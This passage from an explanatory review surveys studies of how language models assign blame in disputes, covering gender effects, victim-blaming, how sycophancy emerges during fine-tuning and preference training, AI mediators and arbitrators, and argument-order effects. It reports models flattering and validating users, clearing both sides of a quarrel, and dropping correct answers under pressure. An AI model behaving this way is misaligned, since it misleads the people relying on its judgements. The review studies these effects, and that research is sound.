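A verdict on the wrongdoer can also depend on who the other person is. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), using 11,270 AITA posts. Each post described a conflict with one other person, and at least 70% of the forum's readers had agreed on the verdict. GPT-4o rewrote every post in all four combinations of a male or female poster and a male or female other party, with instructions to change as little as possible beyond the gendered words. Four models then decided whether the poster was at fault.

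The person being judged is therefore always the narrator, so the models are not judging entirely from outside. The prompt refers to "the narrator" and presents the post as a narrative, but the posts still use "I", and some replies addressed the narrator as "you". If the models favour the narrator, they could assign less blame in every version. This is unlikely to explain the differences below, because the narrator stays the same when only the other party's gender changes.

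The table shows how often each model blamed the narrator.

| Model | Male narrator: other party a man | Male narrator: other party a woman | Female narrator: other party a man | Female narrator: other party a woman | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3.5 |
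| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% | 2.7 |

All four models blamed the narrator more often when the other party was a woman. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree does not seem worth the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared a man who wrote this about his boyfriend, but three blamed him when he wrote it about his girlfriend.

The odds ratios in the last column make the effect look larger than the percentages do. The odds of blame are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. For GPT-5 mini and a male narrator, they rise from 14/86 to 23/77, a factor of 1.8. The odds ratio of 9.2 in the table comes from a regression that gives each post its own baseline tendency to attract blame, and so estimates the change in odds for a single post. For most posts, the model blames the narrator either almost always or almost never, so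 even a large change in the odds leaves the verdict the same. Changing the other party from a man to a woman led the models to blame about 3 to 10 more narrators in every hundred.

Changing a boyfriend into a girlfriend also changes whether the couple is gay or straight, which could itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic partners. The odds ratios fell to between about 2.1 and 4.2 but remained statistically significant for all four models. The narrator's gender mattered less. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52% in the full set of posts.

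The other party in these posts is not always a victim. In one, the narrator's boyfriend keeps dropping his used contact lenses around their home, and the narrator picks them up and drops them on him. The experiment shows that models judge the same conduct more harshly when it affects a woman, which is different from favouring whoever was wronged.

Some of the harsher verdicts may also have been better. Llama switched to blaming the narrator in some posts when the other party became a woman. The forum's readers had blamed the narrator in 44.3% of those posts, compared with 17.4% of the posts where Llama's verdict stayed the same. A bias in favour of women may sometimes have cancelled out the model's leniency towards narrators. But the readers voted only on the original posts, so it is unknown whether their verdicts would also have changed with the other party's gender.

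### Ratings of the harm itself

Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other party in 15% of the posts, on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, the ratings were 0.29 to 0.47 points higher for the harm or distress she had experienced, 0.42 to 0.50 points higher for sympathy, and 0.34 to 0.55 points lower for her responsibility for the conflict. The models blamed the narrator more and also rated the same treatment as slightly more harmful when the other party was a woman.

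The two results are only loosely connected. In three of the four models, the verdict was more likely to have switched to blame when the harm rating rose more. Rises in sympathy and in how reasonable the woman seemed predicted the switch at least as well. The models gave these ratings separately from their verdicts, so the figures cannot show that perceiving more harm caused the harsher verdict.

People may not treat the three measures alike either. Jordan and Kouchaki pooled 11 experiments that varied the victim's gender and found that gender made no significant difference to the virtuous victim effect. Their participants rated the victim's character, so this finding does not conflict with the models' results on blame and harm.

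The size of a penalty is a poor substitute for a rating of harm. In another of Liu's tests, the models set compensation for employees who had suffered discrimination. They awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much for the same discrimination when the employer was a prestigious company, and the human benchmark was three times as much. A large award may reflect who caused the harm, or how much they can afford to pay, more than how much the victims suffered.

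### Victims' viewpoints in explanations

Models also mention victims more often than people do when they explain a judgment. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 situations from online forums that might be sexist, such as a man offering to carry something for a woman. They asked 104 Americans and four models whether each situation was sexist and why. Each person judged five or six situations, and each model judged all 101 three times. The researchers counted an answer as considering the victim's viewpoint if it discussed a bad outcome for the person or group affected, and as considering the perpetrator's viewpoint if it discussed the perpetrator's intentions.

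| Share of answers | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's viewpoint | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Perpetrator's viewpoint | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Verdict: sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Verdict: not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Verdict: it depends, or none | 9% | 15% | 38% | 32% | 28% |

GPT-4 took the victim's viewpoint more than five times as often as people did, yet it called the situations sexist about as often as they did. Its verdicts differed from theirs mainly in that it rarely answered "not sexist" and often answered that it depended on the context. Considering the victim's viewpoint seems to have made the newer models less likely to dismiss a complaint, without making GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 much more likely to uphold it.

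Aoyagui and colleagues stress that an answer can take up the victim's viewpoint without being "pro-victim". It can consider the person affected and still conclude that no harm was done. Of Llama's 26 "not sexist" answers, 19 discussed the victim's viewpoint.

Part of the gap must come from answer length. Many people replied with a short sentence, saying, for example, that a remark could not be sexist because it was true, while the models wrote a paragraph with room for several viewpoints. But longer answers should have increased mentions of both parties, and mentions of the perpetrator rose only from 28% among people to 43% for GPT-4, so the models also gave victims particular attention. The models are all old, the newest from 2024.

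### Blaming the victim

The opposite bias would be to hold victims responsible for what happened to them. Oguz (2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for this bias in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*. The thesis used 144 short news reports in which a driver who was using a phone, speeding or exhausted hits a tree and either dies or suffers a spinal cord injury. Half of the drivers are on private trips and half are delivering food.

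When asked who was most responsible, the models named the driver in all 144 answers about private trips and the delivery company in 69% of the 144 answers about deliveries. In the delivery cases, they blamed the company every time the driver was exhausted and 85% of the time when the driver was speeding, but they usually blamed a driver who was using a phone.

Oguz concludes that the models do not show traditional victim-blaming, but adapt their analysis to the context and to what users seem to want to hear. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the test could hardly have shown victim-blaming on the private trips, because the injured driver is also the person who took the risk and the report mentions nobody else who might be at fault. The delivery reports add relevant facts, such as that the driver had worked 16 hours straight or was hurrying to deliver an order on time, so a fair judge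 could also shift some of the blame to the company.

The evidence that models say what users want to hear is weaker. When Oguz asked how to prevent similar accidents "and by whom", the models assigned about 90% of their suggestions to governments, employers and others besides the driver. When asked next who was most responsible, they often named the driver. These answers are compatible, because the first question called for a list and the second for one name. A better test of victim-blaming would keep the driver's behaviour the same and change who gets hurt, for example by having the car hit a pedestrian instead of a tree. If the model blamed the driver equally in both cases, the driver's injury would not have affected its judgement.

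One small result does suggest sympathy for victims. When a delivery driver had been using a phone, DeepSeek blamed the company in 9 of 12 cases if the driver died, but in 1 of 12 if the driver survived. GPT-4o showed no such difference. Psychologists have reported the opposite tendency in people, who may blame those involved in an accident more when its consequences are worse.

Sexual offences are a stronger test because common myths blame victims who have done nothing wrong. In *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), Peleg-Koriat and colleagues gave four models ten scenarios in which someone shares intimate images of another person without consent. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, all four models mainly blamed the perpetrator, but some answers still reflected myths about victims. Grok 3's answers reflected these myths most and Gemini 2.5 Pro's least.

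Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to answer questions about the most explicit images. Refusals also affected Liu's experiment, where three of the five models gave no valid rating of the woman who had never consented. So researchers know least about how models judge victims of some of the most serious harms.

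## Where in training the bias appears

Testing a finished model cannot show which stage of training taught it to side with the narrator. Researchers have tested three small open models at every stage, and most of the tendency was present before preference training. This weakens the usual explanation that preference training causes the tendency. It does not rule that explanation out, because the example answers used in the preceding stage often came from models that had already been through preference training.

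### Two explanations

Models may learn the bias from human text. People describe quarrels in ways that favour themselves, as Stillwell and Baumeister's participants did after taking one side, and readers of Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum are said to side with most posters. A model trained to predict these threads would learn that a first-person story is usually followed by the verdict "not the asshole", whether the victim or the perpetrator wrote it.

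There is little direct evidence of where in training the bias appears. Cheng and colleagues found that Reddit readers were more likely to support posters who mentioned a boyfriend than those who mentioned a girlfriend, and some models did the same. Reddit is a common source of training text, so the models may have learned this pattern from it. But the differences were mostly small, and posts about boyfriends may describe different conduct from those about girlfriends.

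The other explanation is preference training. If raters comparing two answers tend to pick the one that supports the user, the model learns to support users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues add that this preference can hold for users on opposite sides of the same issue. One rater could reward an answer that clears the owner while another rewards one that clears the borrower, without either rater seeing the contradiction.

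The bias should already be present after the first stage of training if it comes from human text, but should rise sharply during preference training if it comes from raters.

### How much raters favour validation

Cheng and colleagues looked for the raters' preference in published training data. They took about 1,400 requests for personal advice from three datasets and 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset for making models helpful and harmless. They used GPT-4o to check the preferred and rejected answers for the same three features as in the models' longer replies. Each cell gives the share of preferred answers with the feature, then the share of rejected ones.

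| Data | Validates the user | Is indirect | Accepts the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, "helpful" half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, "harmless" half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

The difference in validation on advice requests is statistically significant but small. If the two answers in a pair validated the user independently of each other, the preferred answer would be the only validating one in 0.38 × 0.67, or about 25%, of pairs, and the rejected answer in 0.62 × 0.33, or about 20%. Among pairs where only one answer validated the user, that answer would be preferred about 55% of the time.

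Even that advantage may not come from the validation. For two of the three advice datasets, Cheng and colleagues compared the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and these probably differ in many ways besides warmth.

The differences in HH-RLHF are larger, but they go in opposite directions. Preferred answers accepted the user's framing 19 points more often in the "helpful" half and 18 points less often in the "harmless" half, so pooling the two shows no difference. The fall in the "harmless" half is probably due to the many refusals among its preferred answers. The "helpful" half supports the second explanation better than the advice data do, but accepting the framing of a request for help often just means answering the question.

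None of these datasets includes both sides of the same quarrel, so they cannot show whether raters would reward a model for telling each side that they were not at fault. The gap in validation is also far smaller than the difference between models and people that it is supposed to explain. On ordinary advice questions, the eleven models Cheng and colleagues tested validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people.

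### How training can enlarge a small preference

A small preference among raters can still have a large effect, because training can push a model much further in the preferred direction than the raters' choices might suggest. Shapira and colleagues analyse a standard form of preference training, which makes high-reward answers more likely while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the simplest case, every supportive answer earns one reward and every other answer earns another. The result is then

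new odds of support = old odds × *e*^(*β* × *d*)

where *d* is the difference in reward and *β* is how strongly training pursues the reward.

Suppose raters pick the supportive answer 55% of the time. A standard reward model would assign the two answers a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model supported the user in 33% of replies before training, it would do so in 38% afterwards with *β* = 1 and in 79% with *β* = 10. A five-point gap in the preference data can therefore lead to a much larger change in the model.

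Preference training could make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the questions and the reward model. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-reward reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

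### Three models, stage by stage

Researchers can test when the bias appears only on models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, called a checkpoint. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). It measured how often each checkpoint gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, and showed social sycophancy on the ELEPHANT benchmark. The table gives the ELEPHANT scores as percentages. The base model has had only the first stage of training.

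| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The large increase came with supervised fine-tuning in every model. Preference training added 4 points for OLMo 3 and slightly lowered the other two scores. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

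Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect of preference training may depend on how the developers carried it out. Neither explanation accounts for the study's finding that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

The base scores are less certain than the others because base models often ramble or repeat themselves, and Yang and colleagues kept only the coherent replies, between 15% and 48% of the total. Even so, the base models already accepted the user's framing in about 80% of replies to statements that made doubtful assumptions. But they comforted posters whom AITA readers had blamed in only 14% to 20% of coherent replies, compared with 56% to 74% of all replies after supervised fine-tuning. Models may therefore learn from human text to accept a narrator's version of events,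 and from the example answers used in fine-tuning to respond warmly to it.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. It combines four measures, including only one of the three that Yang and colleagues took on posts by people the forum had blamed. On those posts, preference training made OLMo 3 more validating by 13.6 points and more indirect by 18.1, but less accepting of the poster's framing by 17.2. Averaging all seven published measures would reduce OLMo 3's overall increase from 4.0 points to 1.2.

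### Acquitting both parties

The ELEPHANT average leaves out the flipped pairs, in which GPT-4o retold each quarrel from the other side. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues separately report how often each checkpoint cleared both parties. This rate is the closest measure to a narrator-favouring effect.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
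| SmolLM3 | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The base column provides almost no evidence of how the models judge, because each base model gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the post. SmolLM3 blamed almost everyone, and OLMo 3 cleared almost everyone. The human-text explanation therefore remains untested on the measure where it matters most. A better test would compare the probability a base model gives to "NTA" when each party tells the story. This could reveal a preference even if the more likely word never changed.

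The later columns are more informative. Preference training raised the sycophancy rate by 6.5 points for OLMo 3 and by 1.9 for Tülu 3, whose rate was already near the maximum, and lowered it by 24 points for SmolLM3. Part of SmolLM3's fall may come from missing verdicts, which count as non-sycophantic. But SmolLM3 also became stricter when it did give a verdict. Of the posters it judged whom the forum had blamed, it cleared about 92% before preference training and 66% afterwards.

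Double acquittals were thus common in all three models before preference training, which supports the main conclusion of Yang and colleagues. It is less clear what the models had learned. Tülu 3's final version cleared 99.4% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, so it may hardly have been judging the stories. "NTA" always favours the narrator in this test, so the test can't distinguish a habit of answering "NTA" from a habit of siding with narrators. Asking whether the other party was at fault would separate the two, because a model would then have to answer "yes" to side with the narrator.

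### What the training data contain

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They gave each model 450 questions in which a user described their opinions and asked the model to choose between two answers. They recorded the model's internal activity when the answer agreed with the user and when it did not, then averaged the difference to get a pattern of activity associated with agreeing.

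Researchers checked the pattern by strengthening it while the models replied to 20 misguided messages, such as one about a plan to propose during a friend's wedding vows. An automated judge's sycophancy rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. The rating barely changed for OLMo 3, although weakening the pattern did make that model less sycophantic.

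Yang and colleagues then ran samples of the training data through each finished model and measured how strongly the pattern appeared. On average, it was about equally strong in the fine-tuning and preference data for SmolLM3, stronger in the preference data for OLMo 3, and stronger in the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning data. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning exposed the models to more sycophancy than preference training did.

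This is hard to accept at face value because the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist largely of mathematics and programming exercises. One typical example is a problem about the average weight of a farmer's cows, and its answer contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the pattern may partly reflect a friendly style.

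Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because preference training teaches a model the difference between two answers, not just how to imitate one. For all three models, the pattern was stronger in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, so preference training did push the models towards it, even where its average level was low.

### Preference training without raters

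A second study of OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect of preference training. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that the model initially answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The share of correct answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32% after preference training. On the similar test that Yang and colleagues used, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The objections in that test named a wrong answer and often supported it with invented evidence, so the model gave in most of the time even before preference training.

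The cause in this case was probably the developers' rule for choosing preferred answers, rather than raters who liked agreement. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers treated every answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing them, so that the small model's answers counted as better, produced 0.6%.

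Yet the data contained no obvious examples of giving in, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The tendency seems to have passed through small differences across many ordinary answers. Tülu 3's developers had used answers from a wider range of models, and its rate fell slightly after preference training. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on answers from the same two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled.

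"Preference training" can therefore refer to two causes of sycophancy. A model can become more sycophantic because people rewarded sycophantic answers, or, even if no one did, because it learned sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred answers.

### Inherited preferences

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects their main conclusion. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples. If raters had taught one of these models to reassure users, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same by imitating that model's answers. The increase would then appear at the fine-tuning stage even though it began with raters.

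This is a serious objection because it could explain the large early increase in all three models. Blank and colleagues make it more plausible by showing that harmless-looking answers can pass on their author's sycophancy. In their experiment, however, imitating the preferred answers through supervised fine-tuning produced less than half the increase that preference training did. It is unknown whether a much larger set of examples would pass on more.

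Yang and colleagues made a preliminary check with 1,000 pairs of human-written replies to Reddit posts, where readers had voted for one reply over the other. The agreement pattern was weaker in these replies than in either kind of training data, but that may be because people write in a different style from models. Comparing the two replies in each pair avoids this problem, and the preferred reply showed the pattern more strongly only 52% to 53% of the time. Like the gap in the advice data, this suggests at most a slight human preference for the pattern. But the voters were onlookers, and the person asking might favour a supportive reply more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the people who write the messages also rate the answers, but they did not test this.

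A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model twice, once on answers written by people and once on a preference-trained model's answers to the same questions. If only the second version often acquitted both parties, the bias would have come from the preference-trained model's answers. If both versions did, human answers or the base model would be enough to explain it. All three models in the checkpoint study are small, so the bias could appear at a different stage of training in larger ones.

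Either way, developers who want a model that judges the same harm consistently from both sides need to check their example answers as well as their preference data, and to check which models wrote them. Much of the improvement from ReTAS, the method for making agents explain failures consistently, also came from example answers.

### Victims and the two explanations

A model trained on a forum that clears most posters would learn to favor whoever is telling the story, whether that person caused the harm or suffered it. So would a model trained on ratings that reward support for the user. Neither kind of training explains why a model would judge someone more favorably because they had been harmed.

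Models could also learn to favor victims from human text, since people show the virtuous victim effect and presumably write accordingly. Raters could also reward sympathy for victims. But the preference analysis did not record whether the user had been harmed, and Yang and colleagues derived their agreement pattern from opinion questions that involved no victim.

The flipped pairs could provide a clue if researchers reported the verdicts for each party separately. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven finished models, which cleared the wronged party about ten percentage points more often than the wrongdoer. That gap could reflect sympathy for victims or simply good judgment. For the training checkpoints, Yang and colleagues published only the cases in which a model cleared both parties, so readers can't tell when such a gap arises.

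A cleaner test would give every checkpoint the story, told by neither of them, of the student whose classmate breaks her iPad. If the base model already rated the victim's character higher after the damage, human text would be the likely source. If the increase first appeared after fine-tuning or preference training, the answers used in that stage would be worth examining.

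## Advice, mediation and arbitration in real disputes

Siding with the narrator matters most when a real person acts on the model's answer. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed their conduct rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved, and they were less willing to repair the relationship. Systems that hear both parties avoid part of this problem. But when researchers reversed the order of the two sides' arguments in legal cases, models acting as judges changed between 11% and 58% of their verdicts.

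### An adviser who hears one side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator of one of four dilemmas adapted from AITA posts in which readers had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model set to endorse or disapprove of their conduct. The endorsing model gave endorsements about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

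Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after endorsement minus the average after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
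| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. The reply's tone and supposed source did not significantly change either rating. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received endorsement, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

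One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Participants may not have noticed this, since they often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they cannot show how much of the one-point difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

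*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate three-week study, users of the sycophantic model felt more certain of their views than users of a model that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral model. Disapproval from the non-sycophantic model may therefore explain a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two teams measured different things, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

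### An adviser for each party

Suppose the owner of the broken mug and the borrower each consult an agreeable chatbot. The owner describes the earlier damage and the borrower describes the crowded desk. Each chatbot endorses the account it receives, so both people become surer that they were right and less willing to approach the other first. The owner then reads the borrower's silence as indifference, the borrower reads the owner's coldness as spite, and both bring a new grievance to their next chatbot conversation.

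If the live-chat results applied equally to both parties, each would feel about a point more in the right than after talking to a disapproving chatbot. That is a large assumption, because Cheng and colleagues tested only one party to each conflict. They also chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts for the live chats, according to their 2025 preprint. Someone who has clearly been wronged may already feel so sure of being right that an agreeable model adds little.

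No published study appears to have given both parties to a real dispute an adviser that tended to agree with them and measured whether they moved further apart, so the only evidence is anecdotal. For *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had used AI after arguing with a partner by text. One said that her partner's AI, which had only his account, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) apologised after a chatbot told him he was in the wrong, although at other times its agreement strengthened his conviction.

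Zhang and colleagues then built a tool for both partners that replays their argument as a cartoon scene and guesses what each was thinking. The partners correct the guesses separately, then watch the scene together. Ten couples tried the tool in an exploratory study, which did not compare it with two separate advisers. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a model prepared people for mediation in a conflict between roommates. The researchers plan to run the system for all parties at once but have not yet done so.

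One large experiment suggests that flattering advice need not push people's choices further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect but still did not push choices further apart than no chat did.

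Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. That may not happen in a quarrel, because the owner and the borrower give their chatbots different facts, whereas everyone in the experiment read the same description of the decision.

Researchers could directly test whether advice pushes opposing parties' judgments further apart by recruiting both sides of the same quarrels and randomly giving each pair two agreeable advisers, two neutral ones or none. Both people would rate the same act before and after any advice, and the researchers would measure how much the difference between their ratings changed.

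### Model mediators

A mediator hears both parties and helps them reach their own agreement, whereas an arbitrator decides the case for them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a language model as the mediator in an invented dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

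All 164 participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. In the AI condition, one model decided when to step in and a larger one wrote the messages. No person reviewed the messages before the system sent them, but either party could reject a proposal or walk away.

With the AI mediator, 47.3% of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI calmed the sellers was stronger. Their negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators' messages had no significant effect. Another model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and hardly at all with their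 ratings of fear.

The experiment cannot show whether the mediator was biased, because a person never played the buyer and the researchers never swapped the parties. Bias would show mainly in which side the mediator asked to give way. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, so it had many more chances to favour one side. Both of its published suggestions include the option of a full refund if the buyer pays to return the jersey, which suits a buyer who misread the listing better than one who received the wrong item. Two messages are too few to establish a bias, but a researcher could count the concessions asked of each side across many disputes, then swap the parties and count again.

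### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles two-party construction disputes argued entirely through documents. The AAA trained it on past construction awards, the decisions that end an arbitration, and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The training used more than 1,500 awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*.

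The AAA explains the process in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Both parties must agree to use the system. They submit their claims and evidence and check that the system has summarised them correctly. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A specially trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The parties do not see the draft.

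The system has little track record. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that it had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The firm expected the AAA to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later that year.

In its announcement and its explanation of the process, the AAA does not mention any test that swaps the parties or the order of their submissions. It may have run one without publishing it. A contributor to the blog of ACR-GNY, a dispute-resolution association, asks the AAA to disclose whether the training awards were balanced and to give parties enough information to challenge possible bias.

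The order in which a model reads the two sides' documents could matter a great deal. If it reads the claimant's first, any preference for the first account would favour claimants, who are usually the ones alleging harm, while a preference for the last account would favour respondents.

Human review would probably not reveal this problem. The arbitrator sees only one draft, which may be well argued, and cannot tell that the system would have drafted the opposite award if it had read the respondent's documents first. The parties cannot tell either, because they check how the system summarised their submissions, not how it weighed them. A reviewer who starts from the system's analysis may also repeat its mistakes, as the model auditor did in Arslan's simulated supply chain.

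### Reversing the arguments

The closest published evidence comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, acted as judges and read the facts with one argument from each side. Three of the four models that wrote arguments also acted as judges. Suttle and Lillis repeated some trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

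Some verdicts would change even without the reversal. The researchers measured this by asking each judge to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. If a judge gives its usual verdict in a case with probability *c*, two runs will disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time on average, so two runs would disagree 8% to 15% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the inconsistency came from a few cases. The third column below gives this range for six judges.

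| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversal | Changes expected from repetition | Wins for the party presented first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 8–15% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.2% | 7–13% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 3–6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 12–21% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 12–21% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 28–40% | 51.3% |

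Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost all the judges, the order of the arguments matters much more than ordinary inconsistency. This is clear for Claude and Mistral, but ordinary inconsistency could explain all of Gemini's changes. The comparison is approximate because a judge's consistency may differ when it also has arguments to read.

GPT-5 nano changed more than half of its verdicts when the order of the parties was swapped, yet the party presented first won almost exactly half the time. The changes in each direction cancelled out, so the first party's overall win rate doesn't show how many individual verdicts depended on order.

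Order effects also occur outside legal cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight models that compared pairs of answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed about 12% to 32% of verdicts, depending on the model, and the more accurate models changed fewer.

Hearing both sides reduces a model's tendency to please one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its original verdict in 11% of cases when a new prompt contained the facts and an argument for the other side, but in 55% when a user made the same argument in reply to the verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy, and argue that having two opposing parties largely removes the problem because the model has no single user to agree with. This works only if neither party is the user, since the models Christian and Mazor tested saw both accounts and still favoured the one labelled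 "my side".

### A swap test for a dispute system

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide whether a borrower must pay for a broken mug. To test the model, the employer replaces the two names with "Person K" and "Person M" so that the model can't react to a gender, a job title or a company it recognises. The rest of both accounts stays word for word the same. The employer then prepares four prompts.

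| Prompt | Owner | Borrower | Account presented first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person K | Person M | Owner's |
| 2 | Person K | Person M | Borrower's |
| 3 | Person M | Person K | Owner's |
| 4 | Person M | Person K | Borrower's |

The employer runs each prompt several times and records the most common verdict. A perspective-invariant system gives the same verdict for all four prompts. If the borrower has to pay under prompts 1 and 3 but not under 2 and 4, the order of the accounts changed the verdict. If the borrower has to pay under prompts 1 and 2 but not under 3 and 4, the labels changed it.

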